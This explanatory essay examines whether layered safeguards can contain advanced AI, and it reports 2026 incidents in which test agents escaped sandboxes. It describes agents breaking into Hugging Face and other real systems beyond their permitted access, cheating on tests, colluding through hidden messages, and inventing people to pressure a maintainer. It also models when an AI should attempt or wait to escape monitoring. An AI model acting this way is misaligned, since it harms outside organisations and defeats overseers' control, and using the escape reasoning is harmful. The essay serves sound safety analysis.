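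How much such a proof should change your estimate depends on how you expected the AI to escape. Suppose you gave escape a probability of 0.5, with 0.3 for flaws in the isolation software and 0.2 for everything else, including hardware, permissions and people. A proof that rules out the software flaws lowers your estimate to $0.2/0.7$, or about 0.29. Suppose someone else started at 0.95, with only 0.05 for the software, because they expected the AI to escape through the people who read its answers. The same proof leaves them at $0.9/0.95$, still about 0.95. To change that person's mind, the builders would have to restrict what the AI can tell people.

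## Do several layers of protection change the odds?

A proof can rule out flaws in one part of a box. Builders usually protect the rest with several safeguards. They might cut the computer's network access, run a second program to monitor the system, and have a person approve each answer before anyone uses it. This is called layered protection, or defence in depth, and it works if each safeguard catches what the others miss. In AI work, people often call such arrangements control protocols.

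Layers weaken a common argument that an AI will escape, which is that its builders have to close every exit while the AI needs only one. With several layers, the AI has to get past all of them, and it may set off an alarm at any one. An alarm could lead its operators to shut it down, so the AI has to avoid mistakes too.

### Three layers and a thousand attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three layers misses one escape attempt in ten, and that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. An attempt then succeeds with probability

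$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each failed 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, they would all fail together only once in ten billion times, far less often than a single safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time. Builders who can't make one excellent safeguard may therefore do better with several mediocre ones.

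One chance in 1,000 is still dangerous if the system can keep trying without anyone noticing. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Monitoring limits the number of attempts. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let $c$ be the chance that the operators notice a failed attempt and shut the system down for good. Each attempt ends in escape with probability $q$ and in shutdown with probability $(1-q)c$. Otherwise the system tries again. If it never gives up, its chance of ever escaping is

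$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)c}$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.5$, the system's chance of ever escaping is about 0.2 per cent, because it makes only two attempts on average before its operators stop it. Even if they noticed only one failed attempt in a hundred, the chance would be about 9 per cent.

The low figure holds only if the operators end the run permanently. A developer that has spent a lot of money on a system may prefer to fix the flaw and restart the system. If the operators restarted it nine times, the chance of an escape over the ten runs would be about 2 per cent.

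Layers can also discourage the system from trying to escape. With the values used earlier, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent, so a system that estimates its chance at one in 1,000 would expect to do better by staying contained. Layered protection can therefore lower both the first factor in the escape argument, the chance that the system tries, and the third, the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it.

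### When one event defeats every layer

All of this assumes that the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the three layers share such a flaw and that the system would find it. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$$

This is about fifty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Even if the builders made each layer ten times as reliable, the total would still be 5 per cent.

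A shared flaw may also disable the alarms, but monitoring would still help a great deal against ordinary attempts. Counting both the shared flaw and ordinary luck, it would cut a system's chance of escaping in 1,000 attempts from about 65 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. Better monitoring of the same kind couldn't reduce that chance below 5 per cent.

Aviation and nuclear power have long experience of common-cause failures. In July 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all three of the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. The designers had kept the systems separate so that a leak in one wouldn't drain the others, but all three had parts in the tail. When the rear engine burst, its fragments disabled all three. The aircraft crash-landed in Iowa, and more than a hundred people died. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami left only one of thirteen emergency diesel generators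 supplying power.

Reactor engineers describe this risk with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. When they have no data on a particular component, they have often assumed a beta factor of about 10 per cent. Suppose three layers of protection each fail 10 per cent of the time and have that same beta factor. A shared cause would make all three fail 1 per cent of the time, and the total chance that all three fail would be about 1.1 per cent. That is about eleven times the 0.1 per cent chance for independent layers, but still far below the 10 per cent chance for a single layer.

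Software has a similar problem even when different people write it. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program from the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some parts of the problem were hard for everybody, and students made equivalent mistakes there. Safeguards written by separate teams may likewise share the same weaknesses.

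The experiment also gives some support to using layers, because joint failures were still rare, at about one input in 800. But the inputs were random, and an attacker who knew which kinds of input the programs handled badly would choose from the 1,255 that caused joint failures.

### Seven keys and twenty codes

Yudkowsky argued against relying on layers in MIRI's dialogue on the security mindset. In it, Amber, a philanthropist, thinks an encrypted password file with a hidden key is safer because an attacker has to steal two things. Coral, a security professional, asks why she doesn't encrypt that key with another, and so on until she has seven keys. Amber feels that seven keys wouldn't be much safer than two but can't explain why.

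Coral's explanation is that the thefts aren't independent. An attacker who has read both the encrypted file and the first hidden key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, without going through the code that protects it. That method will work for the remaining keys too. If an attacker had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting each key, he would get all seven one time in ten million. But suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of getting the first, a 50 per cent chance of getting the second once he has the first, and a 90 per cent chance of getting each of the others after that. He then gets all seven with probability

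$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.03$$

Extra keys can even make the system weaker, because each requires more special code. The code that hides the fourth key might contain a bug that lets an attacker read the disk. Suppose that one layer fails 10 per cent of the time, and that each layer added after it brings a 1 per cent chance of a new flaw that bypasses all the others. Two layers then fail about 2 per cent of the time, three about 2.1 per cent, and four about 3 per cent, so the builders should stop at two.

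In Coral's second example, someone who doesn't understand cryptography invents twenty clever-looking codes and applies them one after another, reasoning that an attacker couldn't break all twenty. The US National Security Agency gives the result to an intern, who cracks it in an afternoon. The twenty layers share one cause of failure, their inventor's ignorance. The example suggests that people who don't understand how a superintelligence might get out of a box will build that misunderstanding into every safeguard.

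The failure rate for accidents can also understate the risk from an intelligent attacker. In a common model of layered protection, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Suppose each of three slices independently blocks nine out of ten possible routes. An accident that takes a single route gets through one time in 1,000. But a system that can study the slices may be able to use any open route. If there are 1,000 possible routes, the chance that at least one is open is again about 63 per cent, and the system would need only one attempt if it could work out which.

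Yudkowsky's Coral says extra layers can be wise as fallbacks, provided they don't make the whole system harder to understand or give attackers more to attack. She also prefers a safety argument that holds if any one of several things is true over one that needs all of them to be true. She advises having a main defence that should "just work", rather than several weaker ones that might work.

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that anyone will find such a defence. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that safety will take defence in depth, along with a lot of work on safety infrastructure before and after developers deploy their systems. If that is right, people will have to rely on the fences. The examples of the keys and codes don't show that every set of fences has a shared flaw, because the layers in each example are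 nearly the same kind of thing. A metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, a limit on the length of answers and a person who checks those answers have much less in common than seven hidden keys do, so it is harder to imagine one insight that defeats all three.

### A system that waits for its chance

The calculation that gave 0.2 per cent assumed that the system tries repeatedly and usually fails. A capable system might instead wait until it expects to succeed.

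Suppose that an update or a mistake leaves all three layers open at once in one month out of 1,000, on average. A system that tries to escape every month will almost certainly get caught before an open month comes. But a system that can recognise an open month, and tries only then, makes no failed attempts for its operators to notice. Its chance of getting an open month is 11 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over 1,000 months, the same as if nobody were monitoring it.

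Waiting works only if the system can tell when the layers are open. Suppose that it always recognises an open month but also mistakes one closed month in a hundred for an open one. Closed months are so much more common that only about 9 per cent of the months it judges open will actually be open, and with the values used earlier it should still stay put. If it makes this mistake in only one closed month in 10,000, the figure rises to about 91 per cent, and the system should act. Strong layers make openings rare and therefore hard to recognise with confidence, but a more capable system should be better at recognising them. Hiding the workings of the box from the system would make this harder.

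Waiting is also risky for the system, because the operators might replace it next year. If they do, it has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of getting an open month before then. A system that knows this may have to choose between making an attempt with poor odds and making none.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that deception by an AI is an important engineering problem for developers to address while they build a system and for as long as it is in use. They contrast this with the view that a superintelligent system could easily hide its real aims from testers and "bide its time". They argue that progress in AI also improves the tools for detecting deception, and that defenders have advantages an attacker lacks, such as being able to examine the inside of the system.

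Being able to examine a system's internals matters most when the system is waiting to act. Monitoring its behavior won't reveal its plan during that time, but the plan has to be stored somewhere in the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that how much an examination can reveal depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in methods for understanding it.

They also want most of the defences to lie outside the AI system. Companies already have financial controls, governments have safety regulations, and both can harden important infrastructure against attack. These outer layers reduce what a system gains by escaping. If they cut the value of escape from 100 to 20, while staying put is worth 10, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent, rather than above 10 per cent. But they don't stop a system from getting out, and one that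 escaped and then failed to move any money would still have made the prediction come true.

### Which safeguards fail together?

Builders who want independent layers need to know which safeguards share weaknesses. Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses among seven methods of making an AI system safe through its training or design. They consider seven conditions that might cause a method to fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a system learning early in training to pretend that it shares its makers' goals.

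Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way developers already train AI. In one, people rate the system's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. In another, a second AI gives the ratings. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. Dung and Mai find that these three share almost all of their failure conditions. Using all three would therefore protect much less than using three methods that fail under different conditions.

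They also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) applied a combination of three standard kinds of safety training to a language model with a backdoor. The backdoor made the model misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger, and it could survive all three kinds of training. One explanation is that all three act on behaviour that appears during training, and the misbehaviour doesn't appear if the trigger is never present.

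The remaining methods differ more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering looks for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjusts them. A system that had learned to deceive early might evade representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Two debaters might conspire against the judge, but representation engineering avoids this risk because it works on a single model. Dung and Mai think that the two together would avoid almost all of the seven conditions, if developers can combine them. Both methods, like every other on the list except one, would remain vulnerable if systems generalised from their training in dangerous ways.

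Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning and call them highly exploratory and uncertain. They deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls, which are the layers of a box, but regard them as promising additions because they work so differently from training. A box is useful mainly if training has gone wrong, so it matters that the box doesn't fail for the same reason. Both would fail through the same deception if a system misled its trainers about its aims and the builders chose a weak box because they believed it.

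Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a method that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails when the other methods do. If two layers each fail 10 per cent of the time and have a 5 per cent chance of sharing a flaw that defeats both, they fail together about 6 per cent of the time. Adding a third layer with the same failure rate and the same shared flaw only reduces this to 5.1 per cent, while adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the others, reduces it to 1.8 per cent.

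The same reasoning applies to people. A gatekeeper who can switch off the other safeguards could make them all fail together, and six gatekeepers gave in during the AI-box role-plays. Builders could instead require any change to be approved by two people in different organisations, neither of whom talks to the system.

### Can AI systems guard each other?

If people are too slow or too easily fooled to monitor a superintelligence, other AI systems might do it. This would narrow the capability gap, because the monitors would be as capable as the system they were guarding. The usual objection is that the AI systems would collude against people. Collusion would be a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause would defeat several layers of protection at once.

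*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can readily prevent this. Its proposal differs from Drexler's much earlier idea of confining superhuman machines, which Vinge had rejected. The newer proposal relies on many diverse systems, each with limited information and a limited job. Some propose answers, and others look for faults in them.

According to Drexler, collusion is easier when the colluders are few and similar, interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and have a plan that can survive a few defections. Designers can arrange the opposite of each condition by using many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, giving each a single decision to make, and hiding most of what the others are doing. Any one critic could then ruin the plan by pointing out the deception.

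Suppose ten critics review a deceptive answer and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, all ten keep quiet only about 11 per cent of the time. If they are ten copies of one model with the same information, they may all make the same decision, which would put the figure close to 80 per cent. Builders therefore gain little by adding copies. This could be a problem in practice, because the cheapest critic is often another copy of the system under review. Dung and Mai note that training with AI ratings has worked even when the rater and the system in training began as the same model, but they list collusion as one way it could fail.

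Drexler considers a worst case in which every system is superintelligent, can infer a great deal about the world from very little, and would like to collude with others like itself. He argues that such a system would also infer that some other superintelligent systems are unlike it, that some of these act as judges and competitors, and that joining a conspiracy would be risky or impossible. He agrees with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the argument for robust collusion depends on many hidden assumptions, and that nobody had yet stated it clearly enough to assess.

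His own argument also assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system, both in development and in use. A proponent of the escape prediction would say that a superintelligence might defeat this control, for example through hardware side effects like those Spectre exploited. The reply to the worst case also assumes that diverse systems would have conflicting interests. If they all expected to do better without human control, that shared interest might be enough for them to cooperate.

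Drexler also suggests dividing a broad task among components with limited abilities, so that no component can do everything an escape would need. An AI with a narrow job can still know a lot. For example, a good translation system needs to understand chemistry, history and sport, but it only translates text. He thinks people could get superintelligent-level results from many such services and would have no compelling reason to build a single agent with broad goals. That would remove much of the reason for a box, though it doesn't help anyone who already has such an agent. He writes that the safeguards his approach offers "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling an agent of that kind. He also warns that the same services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

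### How large a capability gap can layers cover?

Independence between layers helps little if every layer is weak against the system. A more capable system is more likely to get past each layer that depends on its keepers' judgement or ingenuity. The table shows what happens as independent layers weaken.

| Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all three fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
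| 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Going from three layers to ten helps a lot when each layer stops half of the attempts, but very little when each stops one in a hundred. Layered protection can therefore fail because of a capability gap, even without any hidden flaw. Dung and Mai treat an extreme or sudden rise in capability as a shared failure condition in its own right. Debate, for example, needs a human judge, and they doubt that gorillas could reliably judge a debate between humans, whatever its format.

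Some layers don't steadily weaken as the system becomes more intelligent. It can't send data through a cable that isn't there, and a program that checks a factorization by multiplying the factors works equally well whoever found them. These layers may still fail if somebody installed them incorrectly. They also tend to restrict what the system can do for people, so builders who want more from it are likely to replace them with layers that rely on judgement.

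Most defenders of layers claim more for them when the AI's abilities are closer to ours. Carl Shulman let the AI out in Yudkowsky's third role-play but still favoured boxing and similar limits on AIs. He thought they would work better with "only modestly superintelligent systems", but that they seemed cheap and might also help with more capable ones. He added that nearly everyone he had discussed this with at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It recommends "many largely-independent lines of defense" to catch early signs of misalignment and correct the system. The strategy is meant for early systems with general human-level abilities.

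In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle, a superintelligent AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, and that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. They treat containment as a way to reduce the risk and don't claim that it would hold.

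Narayanan and Kapoor sound more confident, but they expect AI to develop as an ordinary technology that remains under human control. They think a system would have to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that one which took its orders too literally would fail those early tests. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their claims, including that control is enough to reduce the risk even if the system's goals are wrong, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". These two claims are connected, because anyone who thinks no system will ever be far more capable than the people controlling it has good reason to trust layers of control.

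Drexler is the main exception, since he defends his arrangement for superintelligent systems. But in his arrangement the guards are superintelligent too, and each system has a limited job. He doesn't claim that several layers run by humans would hold a single superintelligent agent.

Yudkowsky has written that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems, and his security professional accepts extra layers as a fallback. Shulman and the Anthropic essay make their strongest claims about systems that aren't far ahead of people. Both sides could therefore accept that a developer should put several different safeguards around a moderately capable system, and that nobody should rely on those safeguards alone for a system vastly more capable than the people containing it. They disagree about where the line between the two kinds of system lies, and how long developers have before they cross it.

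If capability rises slowly, layers of protection can give developers a useful warning. A moderately capable system that tries to escape will probably fail and may get caught, which would show developers that their training has gone wrong before they build anything more powerful. But if capability jumps, the first noticeable attempt may come from a system already capable of succeeding. A warning also helps only if developers can act on it. Dung and Mai suggest keeping other training methods in reserve, so that if systems begin to resist shutdown, developers can switch to a method that makes such resistance less likely.

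## What happened when AI systems left their test environments in 2026?

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems being tested or trained at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached real computers outside their intended environments. At AISI, some of them also tried to deceive real people. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so the incidents provide little evidence about what happens when an AI is far more capable than the people containing it. They are better evidence on whether containment has gaps that its builders missed, and whether AI systems use them.

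Four questions help to compare the cases. Did the operators mean to seal the system in, or had they left internet access on? Had they considered that kind of exit? Was the exit an ordinary mistake or something new? Who noticed the exit, and how soon?

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. Each model ran as an agent, working through many steps on its own, in a sandbox without internet access. Agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

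OpenAI intended to seal the sandbox and had tested it, but had deliberately left one opening that it believed was safe. Agents could install software through an internal service that had limited internet access. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to reach the internet.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet against the rules, along with signs that agents were leaving messages for one another. The people who later handled the security response didn't realise how much this mattered. When the agents' activity knocked out the service on 4 July, the security team closed a known route to the internet and rebuilt the service. By 8 July, agents had found new routes.

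This second exit is more informative because skilled engineers had just examined and repaired the service, and the agents still found flaws in it almost at once. However, the engineers were responding to an outage and didn't know they were containing a group of cooperating agents, so their search was probably less thorough than it could have been.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and 54 days after one had first obtained it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

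OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, when it knew what to look for.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June therefore relies mainly on what OpenAI has reported. METR also warned that some activity was not recorded and that METR had used AI agents to help read the very large logs, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

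### An open path and an open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

The models were looking for a secret hidden on a simulated network. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew the models had access. The models didn't have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, and they broke into the organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

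The earliest of the three cases dates from April, and Anthropic found them all on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it had reached before it published hadn't noticed anything. The count has since grown. According to Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, which covers the company's filing for a stock-market listing, four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and one of them obtained an administrator's rights and a person's private information.

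AISI, by contrast, had deliberately enabled internet access. It wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with each model, so it also had the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

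In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself, but on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

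AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, and says that none tried to. That is true of the technical barrier. But an AI can also escape through a person, and in that sense this agent did try, unsuccessfully, to escape by getting its code onto other people's computers through the maintainer.

The maintainer's refusal is also a small real-world counterpart to the AI-box role-plays. Nobody had warned the maintainer that an AI might try this, and checking proposed code was a normal part of the work. It is only one person's refusal, though, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

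### The training run of 20 September

The fourth case came after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got out of an environment without internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that month that the agent had got past a filter on network traffic. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most advanced models. It has since resumed, but those models will have no internet access during training until OpenAI has better safeguards, according to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*.

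Mint says that OpenAI discovered the breach only afterwards, but the State of California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected it within minutes. According to the state, nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for two more hours until people intervened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports these claims and notes that no court has tested them. If the state is right, OpenAI's detection had improved greatly since July, but its ability to act on an alert had improved less.

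### The four cases compared

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | AISI, July | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed? | Intended, with one controlled opening | Intended, but the internet was on by mistake | No, internet on deliberately | Intended |
| Had the operators considered this kind of exit? | Partly: they had tested the sandbox, and one team had seen an earlier case | Not known to have; neither company realised the path was open | Yes, but they relied on an old judgement of the risk | Internet access in general, yes; this route, unclear |
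| Mistake or something new? | New flaws in ordinary software | Ordinary mistake | Familiar kinds of deception, new to AISI from an AI | A gap in a filter; unclear whether anyone knew of it |
| Who noticed, and when? | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 July | Anthropic, in a review in late July | AISI's general monitoring, after three days | OpenAI; accounts of the timing differ |

Anthropic's case supports the claim that operators overlook things. It doesn't support the claim that a system will find a route that people couldn't have foreseen, because anyone who had tested the connection would have found the path.

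The July attack comes closer to what proponents of the escape prediction have in mind. Before the agents got out, an engineer at OpenAI could have examined the sandbox and wrongly concluded that there was no way out. But as with Spectre, specialists understood the flaws once they saw them. None of the four cases comes near strong uncontainability.

These systems were also not far ahead of the people containing them. If a system of roughly expert ability can get out of a sandbox that a leading developer has tested, a superintelligence could presumably get out of it too. Predicting escape from sandboxes of that quality therefore doesn't require exotic assumptions about superhuman minds. But the builders could have made these sandboxes much better by known means, such as running the monitors they already had, so the failures don't show how a superintelligence would fare against a sandbox without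 such gaps.

### Why did the systems go outside?

The first premise of the escape argument is that escaping serves one of the system's goals. In the July attack, the agents' goal was mostly to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages during the incident.

This fits the earlier inequality for when an escape attempt is worthwhile. An agent that can't solve its task inside the sandbox gains nothing by staying, so even a small chance of finding the answer outside is worth taking, unless it expects a penalty. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

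Some agents also drifted from their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is weak but direct evidence for Bostrom's argument that different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, drew a similar lesson in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), saying it looks as if the model got out "before it even had a plan of what to do with internet access".

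Anthropic interprets its own cases differently. It found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says that the models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise. The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the systems were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued.
- Mythos 5 considered the possibility and talked itself out of it, partly because a calendar date in 2026 struck it as proof that the environment was staged.
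- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't enough to establish that. Its caution is justified, because the research model had already broken into a company before it stopped.

Systems also often left available exits unused. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A few of the other 500 or so explicitly refused on ethical grounds. In AISI's 122 runs, the agents had internet access throughout, and they stayed within their limits in 112.

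The rate varied widely between models, however. AISI found problems in nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and none of 44 with the other five models combined. These rates are unreliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

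How often a model tried to compromise its surroundings also depended heavily on its set-up. After the July attack, OpenAI measured this rate during the same test and found that it could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT users get. A forecaster's estimate of a 0.8 chance that a system will try to escape therefore applies to a particular system in a particular situation.

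Instructions may work less well after an attack has begun. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) summarises a review of the AISI case that Anthropic published in October. The company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act like this. This difficulty is a problem for developers who rely on instructions as a safeguard. METR has told Congress that many leading companies depend mainly on prompts to restrain the models they test, or on other AI systems to monitor them, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports.

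### What the reported cases leave out

All of these cases became public because something got out. Sandboxes that hold don't make the news, so the public record would look much the same whether one sandbox in two had an exit or one in a thousand. The three environments that the operators meant to seal all had exits, but that doesn't show that every sandbox has one.

Anthropic's review is useful because it gives the total number of runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but even a rate that low can produce many incidents if a company carries out enough runs. The rate also depends on Anthropic's decision to count break-ins to real systems, and most of its runs may never have had an open path to the internet. AISI's rate of 8 per cent comes from a single test in which every agent had such a path. Neither rate measures how likely a well-sealed test environment is to contain an AI.

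According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK puts the number OpenAI had made public at 27, about a third, and notes that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. No total number of test runs is available for OpenAI, so the rate is unknown. For illustration, 80 cases would be 8 per cent of 1,000 runs but 0.08 per cent of 100,000.

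Public reports leave out both successful containment, because it is dull, and some escapes, because they are embarrassing or nobody has noticed them. On 22 July Anthropic knew of no such incidents, although the earliest had happened in April. A company that reports no escapes may therefore have contained its systems well or may simply not have checked for escapes.

The tests were also unusual because developers had asked the models to attack computers and had removed safeguards that ordinary users can't remove. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The cases are therefore a poor guide to everyday use of AI. They are more relevant to containment, which matters most when an AI can break into computers and its other safeguards are off.

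### Rogue systems or careless operators?

People who already disagreed have found support for their views in the same events. Ladish said the July attack suggests that "we don’t know how to reliably control these models", and stressed that the models went ahead even though they understood that OpenAI didn't want them to. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

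Others mainly blame the operators. O'Brien (2026) argues in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the breakouts "reveal evaluation flaws, not rogue models". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and is cautiously optimistic that tighter controls can overcome the risk. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November, four months after the attack on his company, that he considered the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame rightly notes that this is his personal view and that the investigation did not measure that chance. His claim also addresses a much larger question than whether an AI can be contained.

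The two explanations are compatible. In July OpenAI had models that would escape if they could and a test environment they could escape from, and it could have prevented the attack by fixing either problem. Calling the models "rogue" adds little, because trying to pass a test their developers had set was enough to lead them to escape.

California's complaint puts the most blame on the operators. It dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

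The state argues that anyone who put such capable models in such an environment should have expected some kind of break-in, not that OpenAI should have foreseen the particular flaws the agents used, which nobody knew about. Like the escape prediction, this is a forecast of an outcome without the steps, based on known facts about the models, the sandbox and the lack of monitoring. But the state made it four months after the event, when it is easy to call an attack foreseeable. The evidence would be better if somebody had said beforehand which of OpenAI's test environments would fail and which would hold.
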